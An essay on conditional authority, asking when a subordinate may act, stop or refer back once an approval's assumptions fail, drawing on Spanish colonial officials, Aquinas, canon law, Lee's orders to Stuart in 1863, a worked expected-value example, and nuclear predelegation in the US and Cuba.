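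The blog Far Outliers (2025) quotes a history book on two attempts to free slaves. In 1674 the governor of Chile resisted emancipation in a defiant letter, which the book connects with the formula. In Manila, where the royal shipyards depended on slaves from Pampanga, the audiencia rescinded the king's emancipation decree in September 1682. It gave those already freed fifteen days to return to their duties or face a hundred lashes and a year in the galleys. This went well beyond suspending an order. Charles II kept pressing for emancipation, so it seems unlikely that he would have agreed with the judges had he known that the shipyards depended on slaves.

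The Crown had some protection against such claims. Viceroys, judges, treasury officials and bishops all wrote to Spain separately, so one official's account of local conditions might not match another's. Phelan adds that an official who used the formula unwisely risked a reprimand, demotion, dismissal or prison. But he presents his article as a hypothesis with few new data, and its main example is the Mexican labour crisis, so it does not establish how often officials used the formula honestly. Not Even Past's *The King’s Living Image*, a review of a book by Alejandro Cañeque, rejects the popular view that the formula explains a Latin American disregard for law. The formula was a legal prerogative, at least when officials used it. The idea behind it spread further, though, and Gloël and Morong (2025) include the misinformed king among the themes of resistance to the Spanish Crown in the sixteenth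 and seventeenth centuries.

### Equity and the city gates

The officials' defence was a version of an argument Aristotle made about judges. In the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes equity as a correction of the law where the law errs because it is general. Legislators write for the usual case and know that unusual ones will arise. When one does, the judge should supply what the legislator would have said if he had been there, and would have put in the law if he had known of the case.

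An approval for one afternoon is not general, so it does not go wrong in quite this way, but the remedy is the same. The driver can ask what the person who gave the approval would have said if she had been at the bridge.

Thomas Aquinas was more worried about who gets to ask. In the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 96, article 6), he imagines a besieged city where the law requires the gates to stay shut. The enemy is chasing some of the citizens who defend the city, and the city will suffer a great loss if nobody lets them in. Aquinas thinks the guards should open the gates, against the letter of the law, because the legislator wanted to keep the city safe.

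He then says that the guards may decide for themselves only if the danger is too sudden for them to ask those with authority to grant exceptions. Otherwise they must leave the matter to those authorities, since it is not for just anyone to decide what is good for the city. In reply to an objection, he adds that the harm must be evident, and that anyone in doubt should follow the letter of the law or consult his superiors.

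Aquinas returns to equity in II-II, question 120. The law requires people to return what others have left with them, but it would be wrong to give a madman back his sword while he is raving. Here too he distinguishes doubtful cases, which need the ruler's interpretation, from plain ones. The two passages are consistent if returning the sword is an emergency, but less so if its owner is expected to ask for it next week, since there would be time to consult a magistrate even if the answer were plain.

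Unlike the guards, the driver who learns about the barge has time to ring the manager, because he is safe on the near bank. How long he should keep trying depends on what harm the delay would do. If he is halfway across when the deck starts to move, stopping, reversing and driving on are all dangerous. He has to choose whichever the manager would most plausibly want, and nobody could reasonably blame him for not telephoning first.

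Canon 87 contains a similar exception with an extra safeguard. A bishop may grant a dispensation reserved to the Holy See if contacting the Holy See is difficult and delay would risk grave harm, but only if the Holy See usually grants that dispensation in the same circumstances. The Holy See's usual practice is a better guide than the bishop's own idea of what it would want, and others can check that practice later.

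### Would she have approved had she known?

In its simplest form, the counterfactual standard is that an approval fails if the superior would have refused had she known the truth. This is attractive because it seems to respect her wishes even when her words do not express them, but it depends on three doubtful assumptions: that there is a fact about what she would have decided, that the subordinate can find it out, and that an imaginary decision can override a real one.

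*There may be no fact about what she would have decided.* If the manager had known that a barge had hit the pier, she might have asked how hard it hit, or sent someone to look. Her decision would then have depended on what she learned and perhaps on how busy she was. On the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, roughly, "she would have refused" is true only if, among the possible situations in which she knows about the barge, she refuses in all those closest to the actual one. If she refuses in some of these and approves in others, then "she would have refused" and "she would have approved" are both false.

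The outcome then depends on how the standard is worded. This approval stands if approvals fail only when she *would have refused*, but it fails if approvals stand only when she *would still have approved*. Her wishes don't support either wording, because she has none on the matter.

Defenders of the standard can reply that many cases are clear. No sane manager, whatever her mood, would send a loaded truck over a bridge with a broken pier. For unclear cases, defenders can use the rule in canon 67 that anyone unsure whether a rescript is valid should go back to the person who issued it. This is a good reply, but it means accepting that the standard settles only the obvious cases.

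*A subordinate who has to guess what his superior would want tends to settle on the answer he wants himself.* A driver who is keen to get home will easily believe that the manager would agree with him. He also knows what he has just seen at the bridge, but not whether she has had a call at the depot about another truck coming the other way. The officials in Manila knew a great deal about shipbuilding and still misjudged, or ignored, what their king wanted.

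Using the standard to do more than she approved is riskier than using it to do less. If he stays on the near bank because he wrongly decides that she would have refused, he has only delayed some feed. If he crosses with the water over the mark because "she would have said yes", he has replaced her condition with his own opinion. Canon 36 forbids extending an administrative act to cases other than those it expresses. Doing less is not similarly safe when the act was ordered. A viceroy who did less than the king commanded was using the standard to get his own way, so the Spanish rules required him to explain himself.

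The bias therefore justifies limiting the standard, and perhaps requiring evidence such as the manager's past decisions, but not abandoning it. A driver who never considers what the manager would have wanted will take his truck across the damaged bridge because the river is low, which is a worse mistake than the self-serving error he avoids.

*The manager did not actually make the decision she would have made with better information.* Ronald Dworkin made a similar point when he said that hypothetical contracts are not contracts at all. The manager approved the trip, and it is odd to say she didn't just because she would have refused if she had known more. Saying so is also impractical, because every superior is ignorant of something. If any fact that would have changed her mind can cancel an approval without anyone noticing, no subordinate can be sure he has approval, and the farmer waiting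 for the feed can't be sure of it either.

Canon law avoids most of this uncertainty by keeping the list of tacit conditions short. Under canon 39, conditions added to an administrative act affect its validity only if the text introduces them with "if", "unless" or "provided that". Under canon 83, when circumstances change after a privilege is granted, the competent authority, not the holder or anyone else, judges whether the privilege has become harmful and therefore lapses. The short list gives people certainty, but it sometimes omits the fact that mattered most, as it does with the barge.

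The better reply is that the standard can require the driver to stop without treating his approval as void. Canon 41 already separates these questions, since an executor may have to suspend a valid act. If the driver crosses without knowing about the barge, and had no reason to know, he has the manager's approval and should not lose it because of a fact neither of them knew. If he hears about the barge first, the approval still exists, but he can see that she gave it without knowing something important, so he should wait and tell her. She can then confirm the approval or withdraw it.

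A driver who got the approval by lying has a much weaker claim. The objection about uncertainty does not help him, since he knew what was false. It seems fair to deny him the approval if his lie about the road persuaded the manager, even though the farm needed feed and canon 63 would have let him keep the approval. The farmer who ordered the feed did not lie, and if he has already paid for the delivery, the manager may still owe him that delivery by the long road.

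## Conditions that can be read two ways: Lee's orders to Stuart in June 1863

Even when nobody has lied and both people know the facts, an approval can go wrong because its condition can be read two ways. During the American Civil War, a week before the battle of Gettysburg, the Confederate general Robert E. Lee gave his cavalry commander, J. E. B. Stuart, permission to ride around the enemy's army. Stuart left with three brigades and did not rejoin Lee until the second day of the battle. Historians still disagree about whether Stuart disobeyed his orders.

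In June 1863 Lee was marching his army north from Virginia towards Maryland and Pennsylvania, behind the Blue Ridge mountains. Joseph Hooker's Union army was east of the mountains, covering Washington. Richard Ewell's corps, at the head of Lee's infantry, had already crossed the Potomac into Maryland. The corps of James Longstreet and A. P. Hill were still in Virginia, and Stuart's five cavalry brigades held the mountain gaps. The American Battlefield Trust's *Lee's Cumbersome Cavalry* explains that cavalry by then mostly looked for the enemy and screened its own army from enemy scouts. Lee needed both on a long march through hostile country.

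Stuart proposed leaving a brigade or so at the gaps, riding between Hooker's army and Washington, and rejoining Lee north of the Potomac.

### The letters

On 22 June Lee asked Stuart whether he knew where Hooker was, and said he feared that Hooker would cross the Potomac unnoticed. If Stuart found that Hooker was moving north, and that two brigades could guard the Blue Ridge, he could take the other three into Maryland. Lee did not mention a route, but he told Stuart to guard Ewell's right flank once there, keep Ewell informed of the enemy's movements and collect supplies.

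Lee sent the letter through Longstreet, who forwarded it at 7 p.m. with one of his own. In his letter, printed in *Series I Volume XXVII-III Serial 45* of the *Official Records*, the published papers of both armies, Longstreet explained that he was to pass Lee's letter on only if he could spare Stuart and thought Stuart could cross the Potomac without disclosing the army's plans. These conditions probably came from Lee, who had written to Longstreet that afternoon, but they were not in Lee's letter to Stuart.

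Lee had talked to Longstreet about Stuart passing behind the enemy, and Longstreet thought this would reveal less than crossing behind the Confederate army. He told Stuart in a postscript that he "had better not leave us" unless he could take that route. Half an hour later he reported to Lee that he had forwarded the letter with a "suggestion" that Stuart go that way if he thought he could get through. Lee could hardly have guessed from this that Longstreet had advised Stuart against leaving by any other route.

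At 5 p.m. on 23 June Lee wrote to Stuart again. If Hooker's army "remains inactive", Stuart could leave two brigades to watch it and withdraw with the other three. But should Hooker "not appear to be moving northward", Stuart had better withdraw west of the mountains the next night, cross the Potomac at Shepherdstown the day after, and go on to Frederick in Maryland. Stuart would, however, be able to judge whether he could pass around the Union army "without hinderance", doing it all the damage he could, and cross the river east of the mountains. Either way, once across he "must move on" and find Ewell's right.

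| Condition | What it took for granted | Who judged it | What followed if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker is moving north (Lee, 22 June) | Stuart could find out where Hooker was | Stuart | Lee did not say |
| Two brigades can guard the Blue Ridge (Lee, 22 June) | Their commander would be reliable | Stuart | Lee did not say |
| Longstreet can spare Stuart (covering letter) | Hooker would not attack Longstreet | Longstreet | Longstreet would hold back Lee's letter |
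| The crossing will not disclose the army's plans (covering letter) | Hooker had not already guessed them | Longstreet | Longstreet would hold back Lee's letter |
| Stuart can go behind the enemy (Longstreet's note) | There was a way through | Stuart | Stay with Longstreet |
| Hooker remains inactive (Lee, 23 June) | He would stay put while Stuart rode past | Stuart | Unclear |
| Hooker does not appear to be moving north (Lee, 23 June) | The way to Shepherdstown was open | Stuart | Unclear |
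| Stuart can pass around the Union army without hindrance (Lee, 23 June) | The gaps between Hooker's corps would stay open | Stuart | By implication, cross at Shepherdstown |

Lee worded several of these conditions in terms of what Stuart found or judged, so they fit the belief or evidence reading better than the fact reading. An honest mistake about Hooker would not by itself have put Stuart outside his authority. It is hard to work out what Lee wanted him to look for.

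### "Inactive" and "not moving northward"

If Hooker's army stays where it is, both of Lee's clauses about it apply, because an inactive army is also not moving north. Under the "inactive" clause, Stuart may leave with three brigades by a route Lee does not name, but under the "not moving northward" clause, he should go by Shepherdstown. Hooker did march north, and the letter has no instruction for that case.

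The simplest way to fix the order is to delete the "not". Stuart would then be free to leave if Hooker stayed put, and would take the sheltered route by Shepherdstown if Hooker marched. A reader suggested this to Eric Wittenberg, a historian of the ride, in *On Lee, Stuart, Orders, and Gettysburg*. Another reader recalled that the historian Stephen Sears had raised the possibility of a clerical error. Lee's military secretary, Charles Marshall, had drafted the letter. Wittenberg replied that the "not" is in the *Official Records* and declined to guess whether a clerk had made a mistake. Even if one had, Stuart could only obey the letter as written.

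One can also keep the "not" and take the clause to mean that Hooker was moving in a direction other than north. This removes the contradiction, but it is strained. A march by Hooker on Richmond, the Confederate capital, would have been an odd reason to hurry the cavalry into Maryland.

The more important question is whether Lee's second letter added to the first or replaced it. On 22 June he had allowed Stuart to go if Hooker was moving north, and on 23 June he allowed it if Hooker was inactive. If the second letter added to the first, Stuart could go in either case, and Hooker's movements hardly limited him. If it replaced the first, Stuart's permission to leave with three brigades depended on Hooker staying still. Lee referred Stuart to his "former letter" for Ewell's movements, which suggests he considered that letter still in force, though he may have meant only the information in it.

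### What counts as a hindrance

On any of these readings, Lee let Stuart choose the eastern route if he could take it "without hinderance". A hindrance might mean any contact with the enemy, only a serious delay, or only an enemy force that Stuart could not get past. Lee did not say which he meant, or how far Stuart should go before giving up. He also told Stuart to do the enemy all the damage he could, which was bound to cause some delay.

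Lee's instructions for Stuart's earlier raid on Chambersburg, which ExplorePAHistory reproduces, were more exact. Lee told Stuart to go if his scouts' information led him to believe that he could conceal the movement from any enemy force able to resist it. Stuart therefore knew whose information to rely on and which enemy troops mattered.

Stuart and Lee each later restated the condition in a way that suited him. In his report of August 1863, in the *Official Records*, *Series I Volume XXVII-II Serial 44*, Stuart wrote that Lee had authorised the move "if I deemed it practicable". A route can be practicable despite many hindrances. Lee wrote in his report of January 1864, in *Records Related to Franklin County Regiments*, that he had told Stuart to "lose no time" in joining the right of the column once Stuart saw the enemy moving north. Neither of Lee's letters to Stuart contains those words,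 although he did write on 23 June that the sooner Stuart crossed into Maryland after the 24th, the better.

Stuart's adjutant, Henry McClellan, later claimed that another order had arrived on the night of 23 June. Wittenberg finds no evidence for it and thinks McClellan was remembering the 5 p.m. letter. But Stuart reported that Lee had told him one column would go by Gettysburg and another by Carlisle, and neither letter mentions either town. A letter may be missing, or Stuart may have confused what he knew in June with what he had learned by August.

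### The ride

John Mosby, a Confederate partisan who scouted for Stuart, had told him that the Union army was "inactive and at ease in their camps", according to HistoryNet. At one in the morning on 25 June, Stuart's three brigades set out from near Salem with six guns and no supply wagons. Near Haymarket they found a Union corps under Winfield Hancock marching on the road they meant to use. Stuart shelled the corps, sent Lee a dispatch about it, and spent the rest of the day grazing his horses because he had no grain for them.

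Stuart wrote that his planned route, west of Centreville, would have caused too much delay, so he decided to swing wider and head for the Potomac through Fairfax, which he called "the only practicable course". In his account of the decision, he compared two routes around the Union army and did not mention turning back to cross at Shepherdstown.

On 26 June Stuart had to stop again to graze the horses. On the 27th he reached Rowser's Ford, which The Washington Times (2003) places about 20 miles above Washington. The Potomac was two feet higher than usual, but he got all his men and guns across before midnight. Under Lee's timetable for the Shepherdstown route, Stuart would have crossed on the 25th.

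In Maryland Stuart learned that Hooker's army was heading for Frederick, which put it between him and Lee. At Rockville on June 28 he captured most of a wagon train eight miles long. He kept more than 125 wagons and took about 400 prisoners, whom he spent that night and the next day paroling. The *History of the Ninth Virginia Cavalry* puts the train at 175 wagons and 900 mules, and says that most of the wagons carried oats and corn. Stuart's horses needed the grain, but the wagons slowed him down.

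On 30 June Stuart ran into Union cavalry at Hanover, Pennsylvania. The fight delayed him further, and he lost 215 men by the American Battlefield Trust's count. On the morning of 1 July he was at Dover and could not find Lee's army, which was already fighting at Gettysburg. He went on to Carlisle with no rations left. Stuart wrote that during the night he received a dispatch there from Lee with the army's location. Stuart arrived at Gettysburg on the afternoon of 2 July, about seven and a half days after leaving Salem.

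Lee had heard nothing from Stuart since entering Maryland, so the dispatch about Hancock had evidently not reached him. Lee wrote that he took this silence to mean the enemy was still in Virginia, and he ordered an advance on Harrisburg. On the night of the 28th, a scout told him that Hooker had crossed the Potomac.

### Did Stuart exceed his orders?

Marshall later claimed that Stuart should have been shot for disobeying. But Marshall had drafted the letters, so he had his own reasons for blaming Stuart. Wittenberg, who calls the orders "as clear as mud", concluded with his co-author J. D. Petruzzi that Stuart obeyed them to the letter. The historian Jeff Wert disagrees and has argued with Wittenberg about it for years.

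The case against Stuart rests mainly on what happened at Haymarket. An enemy corps blocked his road and delayed him most of a day, which is a hindrance by any ordinary meaning of the word. The corps was also marching, so he could no longer suppose that Hooker was inactive. Stuart's best remaining defence for that day is that Lee had left the judgment to him and had not said when he must turn back. Turning back would also have taken time, and it meant using the route that Longstreet had warned him against. Lee's second letter had reopened that route but did not say that he was overruling Longstreet, perhaps because Lee did not know about the warning.

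Lee wrote in 1864 that Stuart had chosen the eastern route "in the exercise of the discretion given him". This is good evidence that Stuart was entitled to set out, but weaker evidence about his decision to go on, since Lee also wrote that he had told Stuart to hurry. Mosby, quoted in Headquarters ANV (2008), thought Stuart's critics were asking for the impossible. One of them, Lee's staff officer Walter Taylor, had described orders that would have required Stuart to ride beside Ewell to the Susquehanna, keep in touch with the other two corps and watch Hooker on the Potomac, all at the same time.

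The most defensible verdict is that Stuart had permission when he left Salem and that the condition for the eastern route failed at Haymarket. He may still have believed honestly that he could get round without serious hindrance. But Lee had relied on him to judge whether to go round at all, and his report gives no sign that he considered that question again after meeting Hancock. (It is easier to be hard on him knowing that Lee lost the battle.)

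Lee also knew that Stuart might stretch his instructions. After an earlier ride around the same Union army, in June 1862, Stuart reported that he had gone farther than Lee's instructions contemplated but had kept to their spirit (the passage is reproduced on USA Civil War Website). In June 1863 he had a new reason to be bold, because Union cavalry had surprised and badly embarrassed him at Brandy Station on the 9th. Lee could have avoided much of the later argument by adding that Stuart should turn back and cross at Shepherdstown if he was not past Centreville by dark on the 25th.

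### The cavalry left behind

Stuart took only part of the cavalry. In the staff college thesis *Shared Blame (Inertial Leadership, Indiscipline, and Horse Blinders)*, Lartigue (2002) counts more than 8,000 horsemen in the four brigades that stayed behind or accompanied the infantry, and fewer than 5,000 under Stuart. These totals are rough, since Lartigue counts 3,000 men in the two brigades at the gaps in one passage and over 5,000 in another. The brigades with the infantry, under Albert Jenkins and John Imboden, were better at seizing supplies than at scouting.

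Lee's condition about the Blue Ridge specified how many brigades Stuart had to leave, but not whose. Longstreet had assumed that Wade Hampton, one of Stuart's best officers, would command them. Stuart met the condition as written, but he took Hampton with him and left the gaps to Beverly Robertson, whom he distrusted and had called "by far the most troublesome man I have to deal with".

On 24 June Stuart gave Robertson a conditional order, which Lartigue prints in full. Robertson was to hold the gaps while the enemy remained in front of him in force. Once the enemy had moved beyond his reach, he was to leave pickets, cross the Potomac and follow the army on its right and rear. This order was much clearer than Lee's letter, and in it Stuart specified what to do when the condition changed. The Union army began crossing the Potomac on the 25th, but Robertson either did not notice or did not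 report it. He stayed at the gaps until Lee sent for him, and arrived at Gettysburg on 3 July. Wittenberg thinks that if Robertson had obeyed, his two brigades could have been at Chambersburg by 30 June and ridden with Hill's corps to Gettysburg the next morning.

Stuart was therefore only partly to blame for Lee's lack of information. Lartigue also blames Lee, his staff and the corps commanders, because none of them assigned the remaining cavalry to watch the army's eastern flank. Stuart claimed that his ride had alarmed Washington and drawn off a Union corps. Emerging Civil War's *Stuart’s Big Capture and the Cost of Doing Business* (2022) dismisses his account of the wagon train as a self-serving attempt to excuse his absence.

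It is much less certain that Stuart's absence cost Lee the battle. Lee wrote that the lack of cavalry had "much embarrassed" his movements before the battle, and that he had not intended to fight a general battle so far from his base but came upon the whole Union army unexpectedly. Better scouting might have let him choose a different place to fight, or avoid fighting. The 2003 Washington Times article suggests that the captured wagons may have caused the defeat, but this assumes that Stuart would have arrived in time without them and that his arrival would have changed the result.

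It also leaves out what happened after the fighting began. Lee's report describes uncoordinated Confederate attacks on 2 July, and The Washington Times (2004) argues that Lee made more than his share of the errors. By the morning of 3 July, Stuart had rejoined him and Lee knew where the enemy was. Lee attacked the Union centre that afternoon without knowing that his artillery had nearly run out of ammunition.

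## When to act, stop or refer back

When Stuart met Hancock's corps at Haymarket, he could have gone on, turned back, or halted to wait for new orders from Lee. Any subordinate who doubts what his superior assumed has the same three choices. Simple arithmetic can help him choose if he can put rough numbers on what is at stake.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose the manager's approval rests on one assumption, that the bridge will carry the truck. If the driver crosses and the assumption holds, the feed arrives, which is a gain of *G*. If he crosses and it fails, the deck gives way and strands the truck, which is a loss of *L*. Staying on the near bank changes nothing, so it counts as zero. If *p* is the probability that the assumption holds, crossing is worth on average

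*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

He should cross if this is at least zero, which means that *pG* must be at least (1 − *p*)*L*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*p* ≥ *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The same rule applies to the rescuers in the miners puzzle, who had to be 90 per cent sure because *G* was one miner and *L* was nine.

Let *G* be 10 and *L* be 30. The threshold is then 30/40, or 0.75. The manager thinks the bridge is 90 per cent likely to be sound, so crossing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, and she approves the trip.

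At the bridge, the driver sees fresh scrape marks on a pier. Boats sometimes scrape a pier harmlessly, so the probability of such marks is 0.1 if the bridge is sound and 0.6 if it is not. In a hundred afternoons like this one, the bridge would be sound on ninety, with marks on nine of those, and unsound on ten, with marks on six of those. It is sound on nine of the fifteen afternoons with marks, so the probability that it is sound has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. Crossing is now worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6.

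The driver should stay where he is, although the bridge is still more likely to be sound than not. The manager was right to approve the trip, because she didn't know about the marks.

He should stop for a bad sign only if it is more than three times as likely on an unsound bridge as on a sound one. The manager's odds that the bridge was sound were nine to one, and the threshold of 0.75 is the same as odds of three to one. The scrape marks are six times as likely on an unsound bridge, so he should stop. If a loose handrail is only twice as likely, it leaves the odds at four and a half to one, and he should drive on.

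### What asking is worth

The driver can also ring the manager. Suppose she can find out for certain whether the bridge is sound, and the call and the delay reduce the payoff by *c*, whatever she finds. Given the marks he has seen, there is a 0.6 chance that she will tell him to cross, which gains him 10. Otherwise he stays and gains nothing. Asking is therefore worth 6 − *c*, which is better than staying if *c* is less than 6.

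The manager could have planned for this when she gave her approval. With *c* at 2, her options compare as follows.

| Approval | What the driver does if he sees the marks | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Crosses | 6.0 |
| "Stop if you see marks on a pier" | Stays | 6.9 |
| "Ring me if you see marks on a pier" | Asks, and crosses if she says the bridge is sound | 7.5 |

There are no marks on 85 of every 100 afternoons, and the bridge is sound on 81 of those 85. Crossing on all 85 gains 810 and loses 120, a net average of 6.9 per afternoon over all 100. Asking on the other 15 gains 4 each time, which adds 0.6 to that average.

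She could instead tell him to ring every time. He would then cross only sound bridges, but each call would subtract 2, so this is worth 9 − 2 = 7.0. Without the marks, learning the truth is worth only about 1.4 to him, because it would rarely change his mind. Ringing every afternoon is then worthwhile only if a call subtracts less than that. Similarly, an AI agent should ask its user before every step only if the answers are worth more than the interruptions take away.

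Asking is most valuable when the choice between crossing and staying is closest. If the driver has a 0.75 probability of crossing safely, knowing the truth is worth 7.5. At 0.9 it is worth 3, because he would probably have crossed safely anyway, and at 0.1 it is worth 1, because he would almost certainly have stayed. A driver who finds half the deck in the river doesn't need the manager's advice about crossing, but he should report the damage to her.

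These figures assume that the driver wants what the manager wants. If he doesn't, he may ring to avoid blame, or not ring because he doesn't want to hear the answer.

### Wrong answers and late ones

The manager's answer may be wrong. Suppose she gives the right one with probability *r*, whether the bridge is sound or not, and the driver does as she says. After the marks, asking is worth

0.6*r* × 10 − 0.4(1 − *r*) × 30 − *c* = 18*r* − 12 − *c*

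With *c* still at 2, an answer that is right nine times in ten is worth 2.2, down from 4. If she is right less than about 78 per cent of the time, he does better to stop without ringing. If she is right only two times in three, her "yes" only brings him to the threshold of 0.75, so the call would be worth nothing even if *c* were 0.

Her answer also has to give the driver new information. If she looks at the inspection sheet she relied on that morning and says "yes, it's fine", he has learned nothing, and taking reassurance from her answer would mean counting the sheet twice. If he doesn't mention the marks, she will reason from her old figure of 0.9 and approve again. He should tell her what he has seen and ask what she knows about the pier, as well as whether he may still go.

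Asking is worth less when the answer may come too late. If she has a probability *q* of replying while the feed is still wanted, asking is worth 6*q* − *c*, so if *c* is 2, he needs at least a one-in-three chance of a timely reply. An answer can also be out of date by the time it arrives, since a pier that was sound at two o'clock may have shifted by four o'clock.

So far, waiting has been free. If the cattle on the far bank are starving, staying put has a cost of its own, *D*. The driver should then cross if *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* is at least −*D*, and the threshold falls to

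*p* ≥ (*L* − *D*) / (*G* + *L*)

If *D* is 10, the threshold is 0.5. At a probability of 0.6 he should cross if he cannot reach anyone, because crossing is worth −6 and waiting is worth −10. This reasoning underlies the exception Aquinas made for his guards at the city gate. A subordinate who is keen to act can easily abuse that exception by persuading himself that waiting would be terrible.

### Authority for when the superior cannot be reached

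In the 1950s American officials had to consider that a surprise Soviet attack could kill the President or cut him off before he gave any order, leaving his forces unable to ask for one. They turned to *predelegation*, authority granted in advance that takes effect only when the superior cannot make the decision in time.

In April 1956 President Eisenhower approved advance authority to use nuclear weapons in air defence. On 22 May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation, which also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. It could not take effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions and he had approved them, which he did in late 1959. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower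 kept tightening the wording. In June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, a senior defence official, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

Commanders could use the authority only if there was an attack of a listed kind and the urgency of the situation "clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the President or his successor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, addressed to the head of the nuclear bomber force, added that commanders must make sure nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority ended as soon as a commander could communicate with the President again. A commander who could not reach Washington could retaliate only for a nuclear attack that had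 "in fact occurred", as authenticated by prescribed procedures. This condition combines the fact and evidence readings, since it requires both a real attack and an approved way of establishing it.

Silence from Washington could not by itself be enough reason to act, because communications also fail when there is no attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander loses contact for ordinary reasons on one day in a hundred, and that an attack, which would certainly cut him off, comes on one day in ten thousand. If he loses contact, the probability that there has been an attack is only about 1 per cent.

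The officials also had to define an attack. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed a draft from August 1958. The draft defined an attack as a major assault that immediately threatened the security of the United States or its major forces, but it also included the example of a single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. Commanders could assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet Union or its allies. Lay asked whether such a craft might not belong to a Middle Eastern country. The draft approval therefore let a commander act on an assumption without checking whether it was true.

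By 1964 the instructions covered four emergencies. President Johnson's adviser McGeorge Bundy described them in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the President first? | What he may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against a nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | Not if the delay would stop him preventing it | Military targets in the air or at sea |
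| Defence against an imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Not if the delay would stop him preventing it | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Reply to a major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

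The table follows the arithmetic fairly closely. A commander facing an incoming bomber loses everything by waiting, and a mistaken shot over the ocean would do less harm than a mistaken strike on a city. Bundy attributed the distinction to Eisenhower's belief that the decision was much less serious when the weapons would hit only military forces. Bundy attached the phrase about preserving the command only to the last case, but the National Security Archive, which published the summary, also applies it to attacks on the United States, so its scope is uncertain. If the Archive is right, a commander whose own headquarters was in danger would have had more freedom to strike the Soviet Union without calling first.

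Accounts also differ on how far down the authority could go. Lay wrote that the 1957 authorisation could extend to the commanders of individual armies, fleets and air forces where necessary. According to the Archive, in December 1958 Eisenhower wanted nobody to pass it down to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, for example, without his specific approval. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted to decide each case himself.

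### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying conflict the always/never dilemma. A country that relies on nuclear deterrence wants its weapons always to work when its leaders order their use, even after a devastating attack, and never to go off by accident or without authority. Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee, in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, that measures serving one aim can compromise the other. Predelegation makes it harder for an enemy to disable the arsenal with a first strike, but raises the risk that someone "confused in the fog of battle" will use a weapon.

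If the President requires near certainty of an attack before a commander may launch, the commander will sometimes fail to respond to a real one. Lowering that threshold makes this mistake rarer but makes the commander more likely to respond to an attack that never happened. Only better information or more time can make both mistakes rarer, so Feaver recommends spending heavily on systems that give leaders more time to decide.

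Predelegation also makes the system depend on the commander's integrity, because coded locks cannot restrain him. During the later Cold War, some American weapons had these locks, which stopped anyone without the code from using them. But a commander who is meant to act when everyone above him is dead needs whatever codes a valid order requires. Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that he can therefore make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him.

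Delegated discretion also depends on the patience of the person who holds it. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Eisenhower's instructions were not yet in effect, but LeMay's plan would have met neither of their main conditions, since no attack would have begun and the President might still have been reachable by telephone.

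Feaver and Geers still think predelegation has advantages over the alternatives. Strengthening every communications link against the worst case would be prohibitively expensive, and the legal line of succession might move too slowly in a nuclear war. Predelegation is nearly free, it can be as narrow as the President likes, and in principle he regains control when communications return. They admit that regaining control would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. Arceneaux, in an essay on nuclear command systems, argues that states that delegate early in a crisis put stability at risk.

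An order written years in advance can also contain a mistake that nobody can correct when the time comes. Under one plan, if the President was dead or missing, commanders could in some circumstances launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan to allow a response against only one of the two countries.

### What Pliyev could do in Cuba

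The Soviet Union faced the same problem in Cuba. In 1962 it secretly sent nuclear missiles and almost 43,000 troops to the island under General Issa Pliyev. President Kennedy announced on 22 October that American aircraft had found the missiles, and both governments feared war for the next six days.

Pliyev had two kinds of nuclear weapon. The long-range R-12 missiles could reach the United States, and he was allowed to use them only on direct orders from Moscow. According to the National Security Archive (2013), which published the main Soviet documents, he probably could not have fired them without codes from Moscow anyway. The short-range weapons were cruise missiles, Luna rockets and bombs for aircraft, with 98 warheads in total. His officers could physically use these without Moscow's help, and historians still disagree about whether they had permission.

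The main document is a draft order of 8 September 1962. It would have let the commanders in Cuba use the short-range weapons if the Americans attacked and Moscow could not be reached, which is very close to Eisenhower's formula. But the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, revealed the draft at a conference in Havana in 1992 and said that commanders had received the same permission orally before they left. Other Soviet veterans agreed, but some historians deny that Pliyev ever had such authority. Gribkov's account also differs slightly from the draft, because he described the condition as an American airborne landing, while the draft also required that contact with Moscow be lost. The Archive suspects that Malinovsky wanted to grant the authority but Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had not approved it.

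The Soviet leadership met in Moscow on the night of 22 October, a few hours before Kennedy spoke. The notes in the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962) are fragmentary, but they show Khrushchev considering whether to allow short-range nuclear weapons against an airborne assault while holding back the long-range missiles. Malinovsky advised waiting until one in the morning, to avoid giving the Americans grounds to use nuclear weapons.

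The order that went out at 23.30 was more cautious. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, Malinovsky (1962) told Pliyev to prepare to repel a landing with all his forces except the long-range missiles and "all Beloborodov's cargo". Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov was in charge of the nuclear warheads, so the order left Pliyev with conventional weapons.

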